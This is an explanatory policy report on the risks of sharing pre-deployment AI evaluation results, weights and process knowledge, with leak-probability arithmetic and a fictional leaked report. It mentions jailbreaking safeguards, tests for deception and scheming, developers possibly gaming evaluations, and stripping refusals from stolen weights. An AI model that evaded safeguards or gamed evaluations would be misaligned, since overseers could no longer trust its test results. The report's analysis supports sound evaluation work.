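# Risks to national advantage, security and competition from leaked AI safety test results and model information

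## Testing before release and the argument for keeping results secret

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its release. Testers examine what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its protections against misuse withstand attack. They concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Most are large language models, which write text and code and can increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A model's developer is the company that trains it and controls access to it, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

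Developers test their own models and also let government institutes and independent groups test them. These outside testers obtain evaluation results, and sometimes details of how a model works, that rival companies and states would like to have. A leak occurs when confidential information reaches someone who is not authorised to have it, whether deliberately or by accident. The argument for sharing this material with only a few people is that a leak would reduce the technological lead of the United Kingdom or the United States, harm national security and distort competition between companies.

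### What the tests measure

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes four common kinds of test. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help someone do large-scale harm, for example by assisting with a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack. A propensity test looks for behaviour the developer did not intend, such as deception or sabotage. In a safeguard test, testers attack the model's defences, often by "jailbreaking" (finding a form of request that gets past the model's refusals). A human uplift study measures how much the model helps people with a harmful task.

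The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives examples of what this testing finds. The institute, a UK government body, found that people without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. Its testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, but of two models released six months apart, one took an expert 40 times as much work to jailbreak as the other.

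A score of this kind depends on both the model and elicitation, the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. On a public test of software engineering, the institute compared models running with minimal support against models using the best available "scaffold", software that lets a model use tools and break a task into steps. In late 2024 the scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A full set of evaluation results may therefore record the elicitation method as well as the scores and, where a safeguard failed, how the testers broke it. The institute left most of this out of its public report, which gives aggregated trends, does not rank named models or developers, and omits the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

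### Who runs them

Developers' own safety teams test their models extensively and see more of them than anyone else does. They also work quickly and under commercial pressure, which is the usual reason for wanting outside review. Hurel and colleagues write that developers may have blind spots despite good intentions.

Britain's outside tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, eleven countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By spring 2024 AISI had tested an unreleased model, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), and by the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. In July 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI was receiving the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic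 and OpenAI before release, as reported in eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Part of the case for government testing is that a tester needs very sensitive knowledge about weapons to judge whether a model's advice on them is any good. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers argued that only governments can run tests that require such knowledge.

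The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's successor to the US AI Safety Institute. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the models would do without them.

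CAISI is small for this job. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and it had no permanent leader as of November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By then it had also stopped publishing its research and been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Third-party evaluators are non-government bodies that test models they did not build. METR measures how far a model can get with substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not give it. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on auditing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says such groups can check whether a developer's own tests were sound,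 try independent methods, and provide staff and skills the developer lacks.

### How the information changes hands

A test begins when the developer gives the tester access to an unreleased model, usually with some documentation. The tester reports weaknesses so that the developer can fix them. The AI Security Institute says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that this exchange is the purpose of its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

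AISI's findings also inform its dealings with national security partners and international counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In the United States, evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, some of which can take place in classified facilities, and a task force of officials from several agencies gives feedback. AISI and its American counterpart signed a memorandum in April 2024 committing them to work together on testing, standards and research. The trade association techUK (2024) told its members that AISI keeps its detailed methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and that the public sees only selected results, with proprietary, sensitive or security-related material redacted.

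Nearly all of this depends on companies' consent. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and changing that would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Its stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The administration then reversed course, and AISI regained access after 17 days (The Straits Times,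 *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) noted in November that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. It listed the lack of statutory powers among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

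The European Union is a partial exception. Its AI Act requires providers to test general-purpose models that it classes as a systemic risk. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", though nobody has settled how much access is sufficient.

### Three levels of access

How much a tester can learn about a model, and therefore could leak, depends on how deeply the developer lets them examine it. Hurel and colleagues use a three-step scale for this access.

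With black-box access, a tester can send requests to the model and read its responses, but gets only basic documentation and cannot see the model's inner workings. The tester might ask for help with a hundred different cyberattacks and record which requests the model refuses.

Grey-box access also gives the tester a partial view of the model's internals. The tester may see the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next piece of text, or the raw reasoning it wrote out before answering. The developer may also allow fine-tuning, a small amount of further training. For example, a tester could fine-tune the model on harmful questions and answers to see how quickly it stops refusing such requests.

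White-box access gives a tester full access to the training data, the design documents, the developer's internal findings and the model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. A tester could also study the model's internal activity while it answers a question, looking for signs that it has information that it leaves out of its answer.

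Deeper access allows better tests. Stephen Casper and colleagues, whom the RUSI report cites, argue that someone who sees only inputs and outputs can easily mistake what caused an answer, because they don't know how the developer designed the model. Deeper access also makes the consequences worse if something goes wrong, and the RUSI report rates the danger for each type of access. The scale measures how much a tester can see, but not which version of the model they are testing. A government tester who receives a model without its safeguards may still only be typing questions into it. That counts as black-box access, but the model's answers could be far more sensitive than anything a customer would see.

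### Sharing between countries

Testing bodies in different countries also exchange information. In November 2024 ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They committed to sharing, "as appropriate", research findings, results from domestic evaluations, technical tools and ways of interpreting tests. AISI had argued for such a body six months earlier, saying it would spread the work and reduce the number of separate demands on developers. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

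The network's members have unequal amounts of information to share. The British and American institutes are in the same jurisdictions as frontier developers and have the most direct access to their models, so the network will get most of its information about unreleased models from these two. The paper that states the worry about leaks most directly is about what the two institutes should pass on and what "as appropriate" ought to mean.

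### Thurnherr's framework

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) starts from the view that both institutes have good reasons to share information. Agreeing on methods and standards would spare companies conflicting national requirements and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest ones. Openness would show other governments that the two countries take their position seriously. It would also let more institutes do useful work without repeating what others had done.

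Thurnherr sets two main risks against this. One is that developers stop cooperating. They have strong commercial reasons to guard their intellectual property, and if an institute handles it carelessly, they can hand over less, at least where no law compels them to share it.

The other risk is a leak, which becomes more likely as more recipients get the information. If a competing state obtained advanced capabilities or crucial intellectual property such as model weights, it could catch up faster with the leading domestic companies, and the danger of misuse would rise if criminals or terrorists obtained them. Thurnherr thinks leaked evaluation results might have similar effects, because they can point a rival towards lines of research it would not otherwise have thought promising. Test methods are also a hazard, because someone could use more or less the same procedure to elicit a dangerous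 capability outside a test. Research that makes a model safer often makes it more reliable as well, so it is hard to separate safety information that is fit to share from capability information that is not.

Thurnherr sorts information that would be useful to share into three tiers by asking whether it could include proprietary information and whether a leak could advance capabilities research or increase national security risks. The answer to each question can be no, unclear or yes. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information. If either answer is yes, the institute should not share it with the network for now, though it might still share it with a single trusted ally. The institute should decide all other cases individually, according to domestic priorities.

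| Tier | Default | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Share with the network | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area" | Decide case by case | Early safety research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; pre-deployment results shared after release; results of tests on released models |
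| "High trust" | Do not share with the network | Pre-deployment results shared before release; access to unreleased models; weights, proprietary datasets, algorithmic secrets and knowledge of the development process; reports of cyber incidents at developers |

The top row is largely uncontroversial, and some of it is already public. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, to everyone in 2024, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it. The items in the bottom row differ greatly in importance. They include model weights, process knowledge (how a developer built a model, including its training methods, data preparation and failed attempts) and a table of test scores for a model that has not yet been released.

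Under the framework, pre-deployment results are "high trust" until the developer releases the model and "gray area" afterwards. Before release, Thurnherr worries that valuable information might leak to a developer's economic competitors, which would damage the institute's relations with that developer, and that a geopolitical competitor might use it to endanger the British or American technological advantage. After release, there is less to protect, because competitors know that the model exists and anyone with an account can question it and form a rough idea of its strengths. But customers still cannot see the methods testers used, or what the model did with its safeguards off. Thurnherr therefore makes the level of detail the deciding factor after release, and warns that developers may still resent an institute that shares results without their agreement. The framework has an odd consequence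 for the unreleased models among CAISI's 40-odd evaluations, since their results stay "high trust" indefinitely if the developer never releases the model.

Thurnherr argues from reasoning throughout. The paper contains no data on leaks and no estimate of how likely one is or how much it would help a rival. Its claims about harm are mostly about what "could" happen. Thurnherr describes the framework as provisional and says that all of its categories can and should be split more finely, since results on one topic may be much more sensitive than results on another. The framework also depends on circumstances that Thurnherr expected to be temporary, such as the two institutes' information advantage and their reliance on developers' goodwill. The paper deals with sharing inside a network of governments and leaves out publication and third-party evaluators, so it answers a narrower question than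 the one at issue here.

### The argument in six premises

The leak argument takes up only a couple of paragraphs in Thurnherr's paper, which covers several of the steps quickly. Stated in full and extended to every kind of tester, the argument needs six premises.

1. Wider sharing makes a leak likelier. Sharing here covers any additional holder of confidential material, whether a foreign institute, another government department or a private evaluator.
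2. Leaked results tell a rival something useful. The rival may be a company or a state, and "useful" means that the information changes what it does, for instance which research it funds or how it elicits more from its own models.
3. The rival can act before it would have learned this anyway. Release of the model, official publication or the rival's own experiments might have taught it the same thing later, so the leak matters only for the time in between.
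4. Acting on it narrows the UK or US lead. A lead is the time a rival would need to match the leader's present capability. A leak that saves the rival money but no time leaves the lead where it was.
5. A narrower lead harms security or the market. Either would do. A hostile state might get a tool for cyberattacks sooner, or a company might lose the return on its research to a competitor that paid for none of it.
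6. The harm outweighs what sharing gains. The harm has to count in proportion to the chance of a leak, and the gains include weaknesses that a second tester finds in time.

The argument holds for a piece of information only if every premise is true of it, so it can hold for one kind of information and fail for another. For example, even the second premise might be true of model weights or a headline score but not both.

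Two of Thurnherr's concerns do not depend on every premise in the argument. A criminal who obtains a working jailbreak can do damage without narrowing any country's lead, so this security risk follows directly from the second and third premises. A developer may also stop cooperating because it thinks an institute shares too freely, even if nothing leaks.

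## What each kind of information would tell a rival

The second premise is that a rival would act differently because of what leaked. How likely that is depends on what the rival gets. A single test score may only confirm what it already suspected, but a file of model weights would give it the product itself.

### Information hazards

The usual terms for this come from *Information Hazards* (2011), in which the philosopher Bostrom catalogues the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed data, because a capable developer who hears that an approach works can fill in the rest. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known ideas is the potent one. This helps an attacker, who would otherwise have to search through countless ways to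 do harm.

Model weights are a data hazard, and news that a new training method works is an idea hazard. A test report that is mostly about one type of cyberattack creates an attention hazard, even if every technique in it also appears in textbooks.

Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effect. In an enemy hazard, someone who may wish us harm grows stronger. In a competitiveness hazard, a competitor gains at our expense without necessarily meaning any harm, for example by obtaining a company's intellectual property. The leak argument involves both kinds, an enemy hazard from hostile states and criminals and a competitiveness hazard from rival companies. Bostrom deliberately does not estimate how common or serious these harms are, so his catalogue helps identify the ways a leak could cause harm but not the amount of harm it would cause.

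### What a bare result can show

Suppose a rival learns only the share of hard cyberattack tasks that an unreleased model completed, and nothing about how it was built or tested. The rival might still be able to infer that something is possible, which line of research paid off, or when a product is coming.

The atomic bomb is the standard example of learning that something is possible. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the bomb's feasibility a single bit of information and explains why it was so valuable. Governments did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, or even roughly what it would cost. Ord compares their position to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets the prize. A government that knew a bomb was feasible could spend with much less fear of losing everything it spent. The Soviet Union expanded its programme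 in 1942, the year its spies reported that three other countries were working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima.

The Hiroshima example supports the leak argument less than it seems to. The United States showed that an atomic bomb was possible by using one, and the nearest equivalent in AI is releasing a model, not leaking a test result. Soviet spies also learned far more than that a bomb would work. By one Soviet estimate they obtained 10,000 typed pages, and the common estimate that spying saved one to two years covers all of that material. According to the historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Soviet scientists had begun working out the physics in the middle of the war, and the main obstacles were a shortage of uranium, ruined heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians, rather than a lack of knowledge. AI developers also release new models often,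 and outsiders test them in public, so a rival rarely doubts that the next step is possible. A leaked score should matter most when experts had disagreed about whether any model could do the task.

The Soviet case is better evidence for the value of knowing which direction paid off. American physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, but Soviet physicists overlooked the article for three years. They found it only after a spy reported in March 1943 that reactors would make plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb. The writer Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, estimates that spying saved the Soviets two years, mainly because they learned of the plutonium route in 1943 instead of August 1945. The spy's report was partly an attention hazard, since it led them to a key paper that was already in print.

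Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* shows the limits of what outsiders can learn from scores alone. The research group found that progress sped up at about the time developers introduced "reasoning" models. In the same few months, developers also relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, let models use more computing power per answer, and had them write out their reasoning first. Epoch AI could not cleanly separate these possible causes. One of its four measures, based on a coding test that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A rival with one leaked score would have the same difficulty identifying causes, and less evidence to work with.

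News of a test can also reveal roughly when a model will launch, because outside testers often receive it just before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week each with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Anyone who hears that testing has begun can guess that a launch is probably days or weeks away. A competitor might bring its own launch forward, but a criminal would gain little from knowing the date.

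A rival can also learn from what is left out. In 1940 the Soviets realised that the United States must be working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started to disappear from the journals. In 1945 the US government published an official account of the project that included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that can stall a reactor. It cut the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence, and the cut alerted them to the problem's importance. If a testing institute always published a chapter on biological weapons and then left it out for one model, the omission would give a similar hint.

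### Scores and task-level results

A competitor could use a headline score to judge how far behind it is and whether its next model is worth releasing. A rival state could use it to decide which company to spy on. A criminal could use it to choose which model to try to get into, but for almost nothing else. Even for a competitor, the score is ambiguous without the elicitation method used to produce it.

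Task-level results record which tasks the model completed, where it got stuck and how many attempts it needed. A rival who knew only that the model was good at hacking would learn which steps it can do reliably. A competitor would see which weaknesses the leader has overcome, and so which ones are worth working on. A state could plan which parts of an operation to automate, or which of its own defences to repair first. A criminal would know what to try once the model is on sale, which is another example of Bostrom's attention hazard. The results lose much of their value to rivals after the model is released, except for those from tests run without safeguards.

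### Elicitation methods and weaknesses in safeguards

Unlike scores, elicitation methods work on other models. The gain AISI measured from a better scaffold gives an idea of how much a good method can improve results. A competitor could copy the arrangement of tools and steps to get more out of its own model without training a new one, and a state could do the same with any model it already runs. A criminal could use the method to bring out a dangerous ability, as Thurnherr warned. Charnock and colleagues put a developer's scaffold design in their most sensitive grade of disclosure about how a system runs.

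How much a leak about safeguards helps an attacker depends on how detailed it is. Learning only that a weakness exists tells an attacker almost nothing, since AISI found one in every system it tested. Knowing roughly where the weakness lies is more useful because it shortens the search. A complete working method is far more useful still, since a criminal could use it the same day with no training or special hardware. It stays useful until the developer fixes the fault, or longer if other companies' models share it.

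Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that better safeguards can make a model easier to deploy, so the design of those safeguards may itself be valuable intellectual property. A leaked account of an effective filter could help a competitor bring a product to market, and might even make the public safer.

### Forecasts

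Testers and developers also record what they expect future models to do and when. A competitor could use such a forecast as a rough guide to the leader's plans, and a state could use it to decide when to prepare. Thurnherr adds that an estimate of how useful a model would be for a particular crime might give someone a reason to break into the model.

Even forecasts from people with the best information can be wrong. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy. They tested one less than four years later. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter estimates were more accurate. Someone who had stolen Groves's forecast would have had a less accurate estimate than someone who read the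 physicists' public guess of about five years.

### Process knowledge and weights

Most of what developers guard is knowledge of how they build and run their models. Bucknall and colleagues list the model's architecture (its internal structure), training methods, datasets and procedures for producing answers. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor that learned of such an improvement could build a stronger model for the same money.

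Researchers can partly measure how much these secrets are worth. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They broke down each model's score on a broad benchmark into the effects of training compute, progress shared across the field, the developer's own technique, and a remainder specific to the model. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The best models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, which far outweighed every other factor.

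Proprietary technique mattered much more below the frontier. The most efficient developer used about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers used to reach the same score. Two models from the same company could also differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, so knowing a company's general approach may be less useful to a rival than knowing what it did for a particular model.

On these figures, leaked process knowledge would be most useful to a company that already has the computing power to exploit it. A state short of chips could use it to build good small models but would struggle to reach the frontier. Criminals rarely have the means to train a model. But the estimate may understate the value of secrecy, because the study assumes that each developer's advantage is constant. If a company discovers something new partway through the period, the effect may be counted in the remainder instead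 of in that company's advantage. The data are also old for this field.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes, in its model of how smaller developers catch up, that improvements in technique benefit everyone. It concedes that a leading company may keep some of its innovations to itself, which could slow the others down. A leak of process knowledge would remove that delay for whoever received it.

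A recipient can use weights with much less work. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a competitor could reuse, fine-tune or offer a stolen model to customers at negligible marginal cost. A state could run it in secret on its own machines. A criminal with enough hardware could train away its refusals, and the developer could no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the danger to that of openly released weights, but potentially without any of the mitigations. It found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. However, Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes an ecosystem of derivative models that followed.

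Outside testers seldom hold any of this. Bucknall and colleagues write that testers currently work through an interface on the developer's own servers, so the weights never leave the company. The second premise is therefore easiest to defend for the material testers are least likely to have. Testers may still pick up some process knowledge. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to infer details of its architecture. They add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them.

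### What developers and evaluators keep from each other

Evaluators also have information they want to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues use sets to describe the resulting conflict. *P* is what one party wants to keep private and *R* is what it requires from the other, with the subscript *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if *P*<sub>M</sub> and *R*<sub>E</sub> overlap, because the evaluator then needs something the owner wants to hide. The problem is mutual if *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> also overlap, because the owner then needs something the evaluator wants to hide.

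Architecture is a simple example of the first overlap, because it is commercially sensitive and also helps a tester explain a model's behaviour. The second, less obvious overlap arises because a developer may want to watch a test to make sure the evaluator stays within agreed limits, but could then see the questions. If the questions entered the training data, a later model's score would no longer measure its ability to solve unseen problems. For this reason, the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark's creators tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. In areas such as cybersecurity, the questions may also contain dangerous information.

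Methods and scoring rules need protection for similar reasons. The harmful leak here is to the company under test, and need not involve a foreign rival. Bucknall and colleagues compare the situation to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and ran their emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer would not need a detector, since it usually knows when a test is under way and controls the model throughout.

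After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that keeping test methods from developers has this drawback, but think the evaluators' independence may justify it, particularly if developers give evaluators more information about the model instead.

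### RUSI's ratings

The most systematic attempt to rate these dangers is the matrix that Hurel and colleagues published for RUSI in May 2026. They drew on three workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including people from frontier developers. Google funded the project. The matrix covers private evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government evaluators, so it does not rate the risk of sharing with AISI or CAISI.

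Each rating describes how much one type of access contributes to one type of threat. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism and that the threat would be significantly harder to carry out without it. "Medium" means that it helps in a meaningful way, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. This is part of the matrix:

| What the tester can reach | Model theft | Rebuilding its capabilities | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
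|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Low | High |
| Model internals (reading only) | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| The model's answers to queries | Medium | Low | High | Low |

Training data rates higher than evaluation data for rebuilding a model's capabilities because, in this matrix, it includes the methods and data pipelines used to build the model. A rival with those would know much of how to build it. Evaluation results show what the finished model can do and where the developer is heading, which helps a rival choose a goal but leaves most of the work of reaching it.

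Hurel and colleagues also place evaluation results among the lowest-risk types of access overall, yet rate their risk of accidental exposure as high. The two judgements are consistent because accidental exposure is a way for information to get out, whereas theft and rebuilding are things an adversary achieves. A test report is easy to expose by mistake because people email, summarise and store it like any other document, but whoever finds it has only the report. The overall judgement reflects the whole row of ratings, including low ones for tampering with the model and for using it as a weapon.

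The ratings are rough. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to revision, and say some of the threats are hypothetical. In the row for evaluation results, they give the same reason for a medium rating on rebuilding capabilities and a low one on tampering, without explaining the difference. That row also covers everything from a benchmark score to a list of known vulnerabilities, which are not equally dangerous.

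### An invented report, line by line

Suppose an evaluator's one-page report on Heron 3, a fictional unreleased model, leaks a week before launch.

| Line in the report | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|
| "Model: Heron 3 Medium, version of 2 March." | The model exists, and "Medium" implies that other sizes do too. |
| "Our findings will inform the launch decision on 27 March." | A competitor learns when to expect the product. This is worthless after the launch. |
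| "We tested the model with and without its safeguards." | A version without safeguards exists, and people outside the company can use it. A spy now has a target. |
| "It completed 31 of 40 intrusion tasks. Heron 2 completed 12." | The jump is large. A competitor cannot compare its own model exactly without the tasks. |
| "Nearly all the gains were on tasks that take an expert over four hours." | The developer has made progress on long tasks in particular, so a competitor may move researchers there. |
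| "Results improved when the model checked its own work." | Very little, because this is common knowledge. The exact set-up would be worth much more. |
| "One weakness in the misuse filter remains open. See the restricted annex." | A criminal learns that looking for a weakness is worthwhile, but not where to look. |
| "The developer says training took a third of the compute used for Heron 2." | Some change made training cheaper. This is process knowledge, and customers could not discover it by using the model. |
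| "We expect Heron 4 to complete all 40 tasks." | The evaluator's guess about the next model, which may be wrong. |

A rival could draw the most valuable inference by combining two lines. On its own, progress on long tasks could come from a bigger training run, and a cheaper run could mean a smaller, weaker model. Together, they suggest that the developer has found a better method related to long tasks. An official who checked the page one line at a time might let both through. The line about the misuse filter is also more useful alongside the launch date, because a criminal would know that the developer has only a few days left to fix the weakness.

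## How confidential model information gets out

The first premise of the leak argument is that wider sharing makes a leak more likely. Testing this premise requires separating the different kinds of leak. An outsider could get a test report through an unsecured folder, from an employee who steals it, or from an employee who discloses it for reasons of conscience. Giving the report to one more institute does not raise the chance of each kind equally.

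### Kinds of leak

Accidental exposure happens when a person or system fails without anyone intending harm, such as when someone attaches the wrong file to an email or makes a folder readable by anyone with the link. In insider theft, a person with legitimate access takes material for their own benefit or a rival's. Outside intruders must break in, often with a password or access token stolen from someone with legitimate access. Hurel and colleagues warn that stolen credentials and testers' accounts left active after the work has ended make every other security risk worse.

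Some people disclose information deliberately without wanting to help a rival. They may tell a journalist about an unreleased model out of vanity, or to damage a colleague. Others are whistleblowers, who may report what they believe is wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, a legislator or the press.

A rival can also learn a good deal without any leak, by studying a product that anyone can buy, and secrecy at a testing institute would not prevent this. Researchers including Nicholas Carlini partly reconstructed the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and later extracted part of a commercial language model. A company can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have done this. Its complaint was about abuse of a service open to customers, not a break-in.

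Wider sharing affects these routes differently. Each extra copy of a report can be misplaced or stolen, so accidents and intrusions should become more likely. The risk of insider theft depends more on how many people can open the report. Whistleblowing depends on whether those people think the contents should be secret, and a developer can cause it without sharing anything outside the organization.

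### An employee who reveals a hidden result

Suppose that in one of its developer's own tests, Heron 3, the fictional model described earlier, gave untrained people useful help with making a toxin. The managers left this result out of the published safety report and went ahead with the launch. An employee then copied the page with the result and took the copy out of the building.

If an employee gives a page of confidential test results to a competitor in return for a job, this is theft and few people would defend it. If a newspaper gets the page, competitors can read about it, but customers also learn of a danger that the company hid from them. If the employee takes the page to AISI, the only new readers are officials whose job is to assess such dangers. If the law entitles those officials to receive it, the disclosure may not count as a leak.

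The employee breaks the same promise to the company in all three cases, but telling the newspaper or AISI could prevent more harm than it causes. The sixth premise, that the harm of a leak outweighs the gains from sharing, cannot be judged without counting that benefit. Someone who only counted breaches would treat the three cases as the same and might bring in controls that stop them all.

Leaking a test result does not always benefit the public. A reporter can reveal that the model failed without printing the questions that exposed the failure, but an employee who posts the full results online may give criminals a working method for causing it. The employee may also have misunderstood why managers dropped the result. Managers sometimes do so because the test was faulty.

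A leak also does damage for longer when it stays secret. If a newspaper reports a weakness, the developer finds out that day and can start fixing it, but if a thief sells the same information privately, the developer doesn't know there is anything to fix.

### The arithmetic of wider sharing

If a recipient leaks with probability *p*, it keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose there are *n* recipients, all equally likely to leak, and what happens at one has no bearing on the others. They all keep the secret with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one leak is:

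1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A risk that looks negligible for each recipient can be substantial for a group. If *p* is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a leak with two recipients is 1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup>, or about 4%. It is 18% with ten recipients and 33% with twenty, the size of a modest international network.

Real recipients are not independent, though. Several may use the same cloud service or email software, so one fault could expose all their copies at once. The next table shows how much these shared faults matter. In every column, each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking. In the middle column, about half of that chance comes from a single fault that would expose everyone, and the rest comes from each recipient's own mistakes.

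| Recipients | Independent leaks | Half the risk from a shared fault | All leak together or none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 19.2% | 2.0% |

The simple formula therefore overstates the chance of any leak when recipients share faults, although a leak of this kind exposes more copies. Other connections between recipients make the formula understate that chance. People may be more willing to talk if any of twenty organisations could equally be to blame, and recipients may pass the file on. If having twenty recipients raised each one's chance of leaking from 2% to 3%, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 33% to 46%.

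*p* also varies between recipients. Suppose nine of ten recipients are careful, with a 0.5% chance of leaking, and one is careless, with a 15.5% chance. The average is still 2%, and the chance of at least one leak is 19%, about the same as before. Removing the careless recipient cuts that chance to 4%, while removing a careful one leaves it at about 19%. A rule that limits the number of recipients is therefore much less useful than one that excludes those most likely to leak.

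The risk also depends on how long the information stays valuable. If each of twenty independent recipients has a 2% chance of leaking over a year, the chance that at least one leaks in a given week is under 1%. A launch date that is valuable only in the week before release therefore has little time to leak while it matters. A weakness stays valuable until someone fixes it, and a good training method stays valuable until someone else finds it, so both can have much longer to leak.

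The formula also leaves out the developer, which holds the information whether or not it shares anything. If the developer has a 10% chance of leaking it, adding two independent recipients at 2% each raises the total to 13.6%, so sharing adds 3.6 percentage points. The premise is almost certainly true in the narrow sense that another holder adds some risk. Whether it adds much depends on how likely the developer already is to leak the information, and the known cases give some idea of that.

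### Meta's LLaMA weights

The clearest example of sharing that ended in a leak is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta shared LLaMA, then a frontier model under development, with outside researchers it had approved. Hurel and colleagues report that Meta did not restrict access to the underlying data, software and model. The whole model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could copy it.

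The known effect was the ecosystem of derivative models mentioned earlier. Hurel and colleagues class the episode as accidental exposure, which fits Meta's part in it, since the company never meant to publish the model that way. But somebody put the files on BitTorrent, presumably on purpose, so the same event can be an accident for the organisation that loses the information and a deliberate act by the person who releases it.

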